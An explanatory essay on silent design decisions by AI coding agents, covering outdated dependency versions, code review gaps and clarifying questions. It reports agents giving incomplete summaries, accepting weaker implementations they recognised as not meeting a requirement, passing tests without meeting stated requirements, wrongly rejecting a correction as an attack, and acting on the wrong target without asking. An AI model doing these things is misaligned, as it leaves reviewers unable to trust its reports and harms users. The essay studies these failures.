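These figures are far above the 2.46% in real pull requests, partly because they are percentages of tasks, and one task may use several packages. Wang and colleagues also used only packages that had at least one recorded vulnerability, so the results do not describe Python packages in general. The models also had no tools for looking up versions.

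The figures also include some versions that no model chose. If a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues assigned the latest release as of February 2026. They list Django 6.0.1, a release of a web framework, as the most frequent vulnerable version across all ten models, with 400 cases. That release came out after the training data of at least nine of the models ended, so Wang and colleagues probably assigned the version in most of those cases.

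The evidence for shared habits is stronger in the versions that models wrote. The package `requests`, which fetches web pages, has more than 50 releases, but 75% of the version numbers that models wrote for it were 2.31.0. For `djangorestframework`, 73% were 3.14.0. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training data, up to January 2026, yet half of the versions it wrote dated from June 2023 or earlier.

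Training data could produce this pattern because old files remain online. Suppose developers publish 1,000 files a month that name the current version of a package. A version that was current for two years appears in 24,000 files, while its successor, released two months before the training data ends, appears in 2,000. The old version is twelve times as common, so a model that repeats the most frequent version will choose it. If researchers then find a flaw in the old version, they publish an advisory, but the 24,000 files do not change. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code, so they would tend to choose the same versions.

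Wang and colleagues did not inspect any training data, but two of their results fit this account. For each model, between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training data ended, so only a minority can be explained by the model's training ending too early. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers supplied a suitable version for each package, the shares fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%.

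Being able to look up versions also makes a large difference for agents. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks in six package ecosystems, again without naming a package. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither agent declared an outdated version from npm or PyPI. A command such as `npm install react` fetches the latest release and records it, so the agent does not need to remember the version number.

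GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents used an outdated version in every run. They typically specified version 4 of the step that downloads a project's code, when version 7 was current. In Maven, a package system for Java, Opus looked up versions in 24 of 30 runs and used outdated ones in 6. DeepSeek looked them up in 14 runs and used outdated ones in 19.

An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and some of these choices were deliberate. For example, both agents kept an older Go package because newer releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. When Sharma and colleagues' tool blocked outdated versions and suggested replacements, Opus moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 cases and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible attack, and in one it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist".

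### How tightly to pin

The manifest also controls which later versions the package manager may install. The line `requests==2.31.0` pins the package to one release. `requests>=2.31.0` allows any later release, and `requests>=2.31.0,<3` allows later releases before version 3.

An exact pin prevents unexpected changes to the shop's program, but it also blocks security fixes until somebody edits the line. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) notes that these fixes usually arrive in minor and patch releases, which favours a range that stops before the next major version. But such a range is not a complete solution, because for 95% of the vulnerable versions that Wang and colleagues identified, every release with the same major number had at least one known vulnerability.

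Twist and Zhang describe agents' versioning as good because 75.0% of the new dependencies in their sample came with some version constraint. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go, 82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#. These figures include any constraint the agent wrote, whether or not the version was safe. An agent that writes `requests==2.31.0` from memory therefore counts as following good practice, while one that writes only `requests` does not, even though the package manager would normally install the latest release. The finding is thus compatible with Singla and colleagues' count of vulnerable versions.

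Pinning also fixes only some of the versions the shop installs. The shop can pin pandas, but pandas's maintainers decide which versions of NumPy it accepts. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, concludes that pinning only direct dependencies adds maintenance work and fails to achieve one of pinning's main security goals. A lock file also pins indirect dependencies, but any vulnerabilities in them remain until somebody updates the file.

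The newest release can also be less safe than an older one, because an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version. A project that always installs the latest release may receive it within hours. Some teams therefore wait a few days before accepting an update, which gives others time to discover the problem but also delays urgent fixes. Sharma and colleagues' tool always requires the latest release, with no waiting period. A shop that handles customers' orders might reasonably prefer to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes at once, but an agent would need to know that before it wrote the version requirement.

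## Why review misses these decisions

Unlike a version number in a manifest, some silent decisions leave nothing for a reviewer to read. Suppose the shop's agent builds the order export so that anyone with a file's link can open it, and the product manager would have objected if asked. The checks that could catch this decision before release are the approval of the specification, the tests, the code review, the agent's own summary and perhaps an automated reviewer.

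### Approval comes too early

The product manager approves the three lines before the agent decides on a link, which it does only after opening the project's files and finding, say, that invoices already work that way. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, questioned agents just before the agents wrote any code, because by then an agent has explored the project and made many of its choices. In spec-driven development, that point comes after the approval.

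The product manager can still catch a decision the specification left open by reading the agent's plan, but only if the plan is detailed enough. A line such as "provide the file through a download link" could mean either a protected link or an open one.

### Tests accept whatever the specification allows

Tests of the shop's three lines pass whether or not the program checks who opens the link. Testing the same lines more carefully would not help, because every test that follows from a specification has to accept every program that satisfies it. A test that rejects such a program adds a new requirement. A tester who has seen open links before may well add such a test, but the idea comes from that experience.

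Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often working code breaks an intention that nobody stated. They took 49 small programming exercises and removed some of the conditions from each description. For example, "Return only the unique values, sorted in ascending order" became "Return the unique elements in a list". The model saw the shortened description and one test that it could pass without knowing the missing conditions. Hidden tests then checked those conditions. For each exercise, the researchers calculated

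intent violation rate = (programs that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one) ÷ (programs that pass the visible test)

and then averaged the rates over the exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests in 94.3% of attempts, with an average violation rate of 54.5%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%, and the difference between the models could be due to chance. The results were close to all or nothing. In 45 of the 47 exercises that counted for Sonnet, either every passing program broke a hidden condition or none did, so generating a few more programs would rarely have revealed that there was a choice to make.

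These rates depend heavily on which conditions the researchers removed. An exercise about prime factors also had a hidden sorting requirement, but both models met it every time because the usual method finds the factors in ascending order. Another exercise asked for a program that swaps upper and lower case, and nobody could have guessed its hidden condition that text without letters should be reversed. Haing and colleagues present the rate as a relative measure. It does not estimate how often everyday code disappoints the person who asked for it, but it does show that passing a test reveals little about conditions the test leaves out.

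Large benchmarks have the same weakness. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) audited 4,487 attempts by coding agents that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. An auditing agent looked for requirements that an attempt might violate, wrote tests for them, and checked the tests against the benchmark's reference solution. A second agent judged whether the task description required the tested behaviour. The audit rejected 34.4% of the attempts, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

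The reference solution also contains choices that the description left open, and an agent should not fail for choosing differently. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit requirements, which the description states, from implicit ones, which follow from the description and the project's documented behaviour. Because readers disagree about what follows, the researchers used the tested models as a panel of readers. They count a model as skipping a requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the new test for that requirement.

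| Behaviour | How the researchers recognise it | Does a failed test count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirement | A clause in the description states it | Yes |
| Implicit requirement that readers can infer | No clause states it, and at most half of the models skip it | Yes |
| Ambiguous requirement | No clause states it, and more than half of the models skip it | No, the fault lies in the description |
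| Incidental choice | The reference solution has it, but the description does not require it | No, the second agent rejects the test |

By this rule, a cheaper version of the audit found ambiguous requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. One task was to add alerts to a monitoring program called Updo. After an outage, the program counts successful checks and reports a recovery when there have been enough of them. The task description does not specify whether the report should contain the completed count or a counter already reset to zero. The reference solution reports 0, and all seven audited attempts reported 2. The official tests accept both because they do not check the number. In another task, all 30 audited attempts gave a setting the same meaning, which differed from its meaning in the reference solution, and the official tests again accepted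 both.

The majority rule is fair to the agents but would be a poor guide for the shop. If most models leave out the access check on the download link, the check counts as ambiguous under the rule, although many engineers would call it obvious. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may skip a requirement they recognise, since untested behaviour earns no credit, or may all misread a description in the same way.

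Code can pass its tests even when it doesn't meet an explicit requirement. For Navidrome, a music server, the task description required a new database column for the paths of album images. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol added the matching field to the program but never created the column. The official test checked only whether the program collected image names from a folder, so the attempt passed. The tests ran just 6.7% of the lines the agent had added.

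### A diff contains only what the agent wrote

The person who reviews a pull request usually reads a diff, a view of the lines that the change adds and removes. For the shop's download link, it might look like this:

```diff
+@app.get("/exports/<export_id>")
+def download_export(export_id):
+    return send_file(EXPORT_DIR / f"{export_id}.csv")
```

No line here checks who is asking for the file or deletes it afterwards. Both omissions are silent decisions, and a reviewer can find them only by thinking of lines that are absent. Even then, the diff doesn't prove that anything is missing, because the project may check every request in one central place, or a nightly job may empty the folder, and neither would appear among the changed lines. Navidrome's missing column would be just as hard to spot, because the new field looks complete on its own.

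The reviewer therefore needs to know the rest of the project. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. Only 6.5% of the comments contained one. The true share is probably higher because the search missed many references. A reviewer can also ask "who is allowed to open this?" without naming anything. The odds that a comment contained such a name rose by about a third with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern.

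Agents may add to this difficulty by writing new code where the project already has code they could reuse. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports a redundancy score of 0.29 for agents' code and 0.15 for people's. If the shop already has a function that sends files only to their owners, a reviewer who does not know about it has no reason to ask why the agent wrote another.

Function is the largest single subject of reviewers' comments. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, had a language model sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes, including these eight:

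| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Function and logic | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and simplification | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security and reliability | 2.9% |
| Build, configuration and default behaviour | 2.5% |
| Performance | About 1% |

The last four rows are closest to the decisions that specifications tend to leave open, and together they make up about a tenth of the comments. Error handling and data retention have no separate theme, so comments about them are probably counted under function or reliability. The counts combine comments from people and automated reviewers, and the model agreed with a human reader on 79% of a sample. Security's small share of the comments could also mean that the code had few security problems, but the high rates of insecure code in benchmarks make that doubtful.

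Reviewers give more attention to changes that are visibly about security. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many comments as their other pull requests, and projects merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the rest. The shop's export would have a title like "Add order download", so it would probably get only the usual attention.

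### What the agent knows and does not report

The agent usually summarises its changes in the pull request. For the export, it might accurately list the CSV format, the filter for the customer's own orders and the new button, and add that all tests pass. A summary organised around the requirements tends to omit decisions that none of them cover.

The agent may still know about the decision. Wang and Zhang studied a related failure, which they call specification satisficing, where an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement but commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. A silent decision differs because every option satisfies the specification. But in both cases, an agent can weigh a choice in its reasoning without treating it as something to report.

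One example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to let a conversion partly succeed when some fields are faulty, then let the user repair those fields with new data "while preserving structured fields". An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the faulty fields, which is correct. It then decided to merge all the new data with the old, which can overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

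Wang and Zhang sort the reasons for such choices into four types. The agent interprets the requirement differently, assumes that some cases will not arise, implements a weaker version, or sees a conflict with another requirement. At the shop, for example, an agent might assume that nobody will ever share a download link.

To bring out these choices, the researchers interrupted the agent before it wrote code, with a message that appeared to come from whoever had written the task description. It said that the description might be revised and asked where the agent had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. The agent could then answer by advising on the text, without having to admit a mistake. This brought out 90 choices in 61 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and 227 in 105 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent was still weighing some of these choices.

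Further messages dropped the pretence and told the agent to check each choice against the description. Over four runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, the average success rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2%. When the researchers asked directly, without the adviser role, the rate in one run was 43.4%, the same as with no question. The full method reached 49.6%, a difference of seven tasks, but results varied by about three percentage points between runs. The comparison measured success rates, so it does not show that the direct question brought out fewer choices.

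A summary can therefore omit a decision for two different reasons. The agent may have considered a login check for the link and dropped it, in which case it could report this if asked in the right way. Or it may have copied the open invoice links without considering anything else. Wang and Zhang looked for departures from stated requirements and questioned agents before the code existed, so their results cannot show how common each case is.

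Reviewers respond to how agents describe their work. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) suggests that clearly organised descriptions may help reviewers understand what a change is for, although the changes with clearer descriptions may also have been simpler. Reviewers may also notice when a description does not match the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which projects were less likely to accept pull requests with such mismatches. But if the description never mentions the link, reviewers have no mismatch to notice.

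### How much review agents' code receives

A reviewer who might have thought of the access check still has to look at the code. Duma and colleagues examined the 33,596 agent pull requests that Singla and colleagues used to study dependencies, and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of those with a review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, so people had reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

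In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the two groups' work was reviewed at similar rates. Some review took place on 71.1% of agents' pull requests and 65.5% of people's. Calculated from the published counts, the share with at least one human reviewer was 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. The comments differed, however. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

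The share of agent pull requests that receive review comments varies between samples. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found them on only 9.4% of agents' pull requests. The developer who started the agent may have read the code closely before submitting it, but these figures would not include that because it leaves no trace on GitHub.

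Review habits have also changed since the first half of 2025, the period much of this evidence comes from. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed repositories for longer and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Which group appears to get more independent review depends on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as the author.

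Individual reviewers may also become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval but not the predicted decline in the language of the comments. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no measure of code quality.

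Some results, however, suggest that AI-generated code gets more review than human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although projects merged them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

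The size of a change has a clearer effect on whether it is merged than on what reviewers notice in it. Farrag summarises two studies in which projects merged larger agent changes less often, and an older study of human changes in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. One missing check is plausibly harder to notice among 2,000 new lines than among 20, but none of these studies measured this by planting silent decisions and counting how many the reviewers found. Researchers also disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's.

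Practitioners offer further explanations in the 3,100 blog posts and forum discussions from which Agarwal and colleagues built a theory. Many developers describe skimming because there is too much code, or reviewing less carefully because it looks polished. Others complain that nobody can explain why an agent's code is the way it is, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intention before judging the result. This complaint fits silent decisions well, since a reviewer cannot compare an open link with an intention that nobody formed. The researchers present these explanations as hypotheses for later studies to test.

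### Automated reviewers may share the author's defaults

The shop could run an automated reviewer, which does not get tired, on every pull request. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the agent leaves out the access check in 60% of such features. A reviewer that misses 30% of these omissions lets 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of all such features through without the check. If the reviewer treats open links as normal and misses 90% of the omissions, the figure is 54%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the number of reviewers matters less than whether they miss the same things.

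There is good evidence that models share defaults when they write code. All 30 attempts at one DeepSWE task used the same unstated meaning for a setting, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested made the same small choices almost every time. But a model that writes open links by habit might still object to one in a review, because reviewing is a different task.

The closest evidence comes from agents checking their own work. Wang and Zhang compared their method with three established self-correction methods, which raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate of 44.3% by at most two percentage points. One of these, DeCRIM, breaks the task description into a list of requirements and checks the result against each, but it made no difference on average. Such a list would have no entry for a decision that the description leaves open.

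A separate reviewer can do better. The auditing agent in Yao and colleagues' framework ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and still found violations in code written by OpenAI models. But it was checking for breaches of the task description and had a reference solution to compare the code with. The shop has no such reference, because it has no second export program that shows what a protected link looks like.

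Developers disagree about commercial tools too. One source in Agarwal and colleagues' collection reports that CodeRabbit caught about 82% of planted bugs, while another complains that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under load. A planted bug has a known right answer, so it is easier to catch than a choice whose right answer depends on what the product manager wants.

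### What the shop can still fix after release

A team might reasonably accept some of these misses. Monitoring can reveal many problems once customers use the software, and an agent can rewrite the faulty part in minutes. Thorough review takes time on every change, including the many that contain nothing harmful. For example, if large exports use up the server's memory, the program restarts, somebody sees the alert, and the agent switches to streaming. Customers then download their files again.

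Data on what happens after merging gives this view some support. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that projects later reverted 6.1% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Code from all five agents together was also less likely than human code to contain a "security smell", a suspicious pattern such as a password written into the program. However, a project reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a scan for suspicious patterns in added code can easily fail to detect that a check is missing.

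Monitoring and rewriting help much less when the damage lies outside the code.

| Decision | What monitoring is likely to show | What a rewrite leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Load all orders into memory | High memory use and restarts | Little, because customers can try again |
| Send a partial file after a failed query | A successful download and perhaps a line in the log | Tax returns and accounts based on the partial files |
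| Let anyone open the link | Ordinary successful downloads | The copies that strangers already have |
| Delete old orders after a year | A deletion job that runs without errors | Orders that are no longer in any backup |
| Keep no record of who opened a file | Nothing | The missing history |

The open link is especially hard to detect because a stranger's download looks like a customer's. In the Moltbook case, outside researchers found the exposed database. Fixing the access rule takes minutes, but it can't recover files that have already been downloaded.

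Whether lost data can be recovered depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and a customer asks for a deleted invoice after 45, the shop cannot restore it, even after correcting the program. The problem in the last row of the table makes the one in the third row worse. When the shop closes the link, it will want to tell the affected customers, but without a record of downloads it cannot work out whose files strangers opened.

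## Deciding when to ask first

The shop's agent could have avoided the open link by asking the product manager which people may open the file. It could also have asked what to name the file, how to write the dates and which order to list first. A product manager who has to answer forty such questions will probably stop reading them carefully, so the agent needs a rule for choosing the few that matter.

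### How Spec Kit limits questions

Spec Kit guides a coding agent with written instructions. In skills.sh's copy of the instructions for drafting a specification, *speckit-specify*, the agent fills most gaps with guesses based on context and industry standards. It may mark a gap as needing clarification only if the choice strongly affects the feature's scope or its users, several reasonable readings have different implications, and no reasonable default exists.

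A draft can contain at most three such markers. If more gaps qualify, the agent marks the three most critical and guesses the rest. Gaps in scope rank highest, followed by security and privacy, user experience, and technical details. The agent presents its questions together, with suggested answers and their consequences, and waits for the replies. It lists its guesses in the specification's Assumptions section. A guess listed there is no longer a silent decision if the entry states what the agent chose.

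An optional second step, called clarify, comes between the specification and the plan. GitHub Spec Kit's *speckit-clarify* limits it to five questions. Documentation hosted by Mintlify, a publishing platform for software manuals, describes how the agent picks them. It checks the specification against eight groups of topics, including the data model, failure handling, and qualities such as performance and security, and rates each as clear, partial or missing. It then ranks the possible questions by

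priority = impact × uncertainty

A question has high impact if its answer would change the architecture, the data or the user's experience, and high uncertainty if the text has several reasonable interpretations. The agent asks one question at a time, recommends an answer, and writes the reply into the specification before continuing. The person can type "yes" to accept a recommendation or "done" to end the session. In the documentation's example, the answers establish that login tokens expire after one hour and that the system must support data export and deletion under the GDPR.

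The clarify step leaves frameworks, code organisation, log formats and variable names to the planning phase. The boundary is unclear, because one of the sample questions asks whether to store data in MongoDB, PostgreSQL or SQLite, even though the instructions for drafting a specification exclude such technical choices. A log format can also matter more than it appears to, since it may determine whether passwords are logged.

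### Subjects that the agent should not ask about

The drafting instructions on skills.sh include a list headed "Examples of reasonable defaults (don't ask about these)", which covers retention, performance, error handling, authentication and how programs connect to each other.

| Subject | Default in the instructions | What remains open for the order export |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Standard practice in the industry | How many days the file stays on the server |
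| Performance | What people expect of ordinary web and mobile apps | Whether the export must handle 200,000 orders |
| Error handling | Friendly messages with appropriate fallbacks | Whether a customer may receive half a file |
| Authentication | An ordinary login session or OAuth2, a common standard for granting access | How long a login lasts |

For access, the instructions list only permissions as a subject that may need a question. Permissions determine what a customer may open, while authentication, which is not listed, establishes who the customer is. Packages belong in the plan.

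Defaults like these are convenient for a to-do list, and an agent that can ask only three questions has to guess most things anyway. But several of the defaults don't specify a value. The GDPR requires the shop to work out its own retention period, so a product manager who read "industry-standard retention" in the Assumptions section would learn that there was a choice but not what it was. The default for error handling also encourages fallbacks, which can make a file look complete when a query has failed.

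Another guide hosted by Mintlify, on the drafting step, advises users to "Trust the AI for Defaults" on the same four subjects and to specify them only if their requirements differ significantly from the standard. A product manager who has never thought about how long export files stay on a server cannot tell whether the shop's requirements differ. The clarify step can make up for this, because its possible topics include retention policies, performance targets and error recovery. A user can also direct it towards security or privacy. But a team that skips this optional step will get the defaults unless somebody raises the subject.

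### Whether agents notice omissions

A limit of three or five questions is useful only if the agent finds the right gaps. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested this ability on 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes. Each agent received the original proposal, the project's code and earlier proposals, then listed problems and suggested changes. Language models compared the lists with 1,726 criteria drawn from the projects' expert reviews.

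Omissions made up 58.0% of the deficiencies the experts raised. On average, the agents satisfied only 22.8% of the criteria about omissions, a lower share than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that would not solve the problem. For example, one Kubernetes proposal let an application divide its work into several groups, each needing room for all its parts at once. The proposal did not specify whether one group could start while another was still waiting for room. A reader had to imagine that situation to notice the gap, because no sentence in the proposal was wrong or vague on this point.

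The 22.8% is an average over 23 combinations of model and effort setting, some of them small and cheap, so the best agents did better. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort scored best overall, with 0.447 out of 1. But 35.6% of the criteria were not satisfied by any agent. The standard was demanding, because each discussion had 15 reviewers on average, and a single expert would presumably miss many of the same points. Agents also got no credit for valid problems that the experts had not mentioned.

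Even when agents found a deficiency, they satisfied only 47% of the criteria for resolving it. This supports asking first, because an agent that has found a deficiency often does not know how the people responsible would resolve it. The agents in this test only reviewed documents and could not ask anyone questions, so the results do not show how often they would have asked.

### Whether agents ask

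Practitioners disagree about how much they can rely on agents to ask questions. Claudino and colleagues interviewed one who saw little need to specify failure handling in advance because "an agent will typically ask what you want to do when something fails". Another had seen agents "just assume something".

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could cause. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions. They tested five combinations of agent and model, all of which could act without asking permission.

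When agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. As a share of all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often stopped without acting. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

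The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They asked more often when the target was vague, but the potential damage made almost no difference to whether they acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when it was low and 64.0% when it was high. Ji and colleagues suggest that several possible targets give an agent something concrete to ask about, while danger alone does not. An omission in a specification may be even less likely to prompt a question. The shop's three lines never mention a link, so they contain no vague reference to one that an agent could ask about.

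The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier to ask the user, but they did not test this. The study used small or older models, and newer ones may behave differently. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents also asked few clarifying questions when a task left its constraints unclear, and they followed unclear constraints less well.

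### What questions can achieve

Asking helps a great deal when somebody knows the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent started with an incomplete request and could ask any number of questions of a simulated client, a second agent with the full requirements. It then had to write the software without further help.

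| Share of tasks that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore recovered 62% of the difference between no information and full information for the first model, and 52% for the second. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

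These gains are probably larger than most teams would see. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, and the simulated client could answer every question. The tests also required particular input and output formats, so an agent that could not ask might fail with a program that a real client would have accepted. Even after the client had fully explained a missing requirement, the agents described it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases.

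Choosing good questions is difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods letting the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, generates several programs from the same text and asks about places where their behaviour differs. According to *CONTRA*, this produces many unnecessary questions. Zhu and colleagues found that models often share defaults, so ClarifyGPT could also miss the choices that matter here. If all the generated exports used open links, for example, it would not ask about that choice.

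*CONTRA* selects only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With all four agents tested, it achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. Agents can also learn when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to judge the value of a question and tested it on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was necessary in about 84% of all cases. Some other methods asked questions about as often but were much worse at judging when they were necessary, so asking often doesn't show good judgement.

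### Better specifications and fewer bug fixes

If questions lead to better specifications, teams might expect to spend less time on repairs. The best available data come from Claudino and colleagues, who scored repositories on specification quality. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third, 20.0% in the middle third and 20.4% in the bottom third, so they did not fall steadily as specification quality rose. Across all scores, the correlation was weak (−0.21).

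The researchers did not control for the larger number of contributors in the top third or for other differences between the projects. Larger teams may have more testers and reviewers, which could reduce bug fixes regardless of the specification. A project with many contributors also has more reason to write things down, so team size may influence the specification rather than the other way around.

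A project can have a lower share of bug fixes but a higher number of them. The median repository in the top third had 942 commits, and the median in the bottom third had 439. Applying the percentages to these medians gives about 111 bug fixes in the top group and 90 in the bottom group. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the share can fall because a project adds more of other kinds of commits. The researchers also identified bug fixes from the opening words of commit messages, such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so a project's result depends partly on how its contributors write those messages.

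The benefit may still be real, but a team cannot expect to cut its bug fixes by 42% by asking more questions. An experiment that gave similar teams better or worse specifications would be more informative.

### Comparing silence, recording and asking

A simple cost model helps to decide which gaps deserve a question. Suppose the agent is about to choose an option. Let *p* be the chance that the approver would have wanted a different one, and *L* the loss if the wrong choice remains in the software. The agent has three courses of action:

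- Choose silently, at an expected cost of *pL*.
- Ask first, at a cost of *a* for the person's time and the delay.
- Choose and write a short decision record, at an expected cost of *r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *pqF*.

*r* is the cost of writing and reading the record, *q* is the chance that a reader catches a wrong choice, and *F* is the cost of fixing a wrong choice once it is caught. The term *p*(1 − *q*)*L* covers wrong choices that nobody catches, and *pqF* covers those that a reader catches.

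The following table uses *p* = 0.3, *a* = 20, *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, with costs in dollars. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Decision | *L* | *F* | Silence | Recording | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the file | 5 | 5 | **1.50** | 3.50 | 20 |
| Date format | 50 | 20 | 15 | **12.50** | 20 |
| Who can open the link | 20,000 | 200 | 6,000 | 3,032 | **20** |

For the date format, the expected total for recording is 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 12.50. If *F* stays at 20, silence has the lowest total for losses below about 33, recording for losses between 33 and 100, and asking for losses above 100. A record does not help with the file name, because the loss from fixing a bad name is as large as the loss from keeping it.

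Recording an assumption helps only if somebody reads the record. For the date format, recording is worse than silence once *q* falls below about 22%. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who had built tools for spec-driven development. Most of the others read only parts of specifications or left the reading to other agents. An assumption in the middle of a long specification may therefore have a low *q*, even on a team that approves every document.

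The reader also has to catch the mistake in time. If somebody reads about the open link only after strangers have downloaded the files, fixing the code does not undo the harm, and *F* is nearly equal to *L*. Recording the decision then costs about 6,002, slightly more than saying nothing.

The formula for asking assumes that the answer is right and that the agent follows it. If the link still turned out wrong 5% of the time, asking would cost 20 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,020, which is much more than 20 but still far below the alternatives. But one answer can also settle many later choices. If the product manager's rule about links goes into the instruction file and applies to ten features, the question costs 2 per feature.

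### Too many questions and poor estimates

In the model, *a* is a fixed cost, but each additional question makes careful answers less likely. Suppose the export involves forty choices, of which 36 resemble the file name, three the date format and one the link. Asking about all of them costs 800. Taking the lowest-cost course for each costs 111.50, with 54 for the silent choices, 37.50 for the records and 20 for the question about the link. Staying silent about everything costs 6,099, almost all of it because of the link, so that one question provides nearly all of the benefit.

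If the product manager answers "yes" to all forty questions without reading them, the questions take up time and the shop still gets the agent's defaults. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably fine, so the figure does not prove that people approve without looking, but Anthropic treats approval fatigue as a real problem. Spec Kit's recommended answers make replying quicker but also make careless agreement easier, and the documentation on Mintlify advises users to accept them unless they have specific constraints.

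A limit on questions protects people's attention, but it does not depend on the stakes. If four gaps in a draft could each cost the shop 20,000, Spec Kit's first step still allows only three markers. For a small change to a page's colours, even one question may be too many. One tool maker whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that the rigour of a specification should depend on how serious a failure would be.

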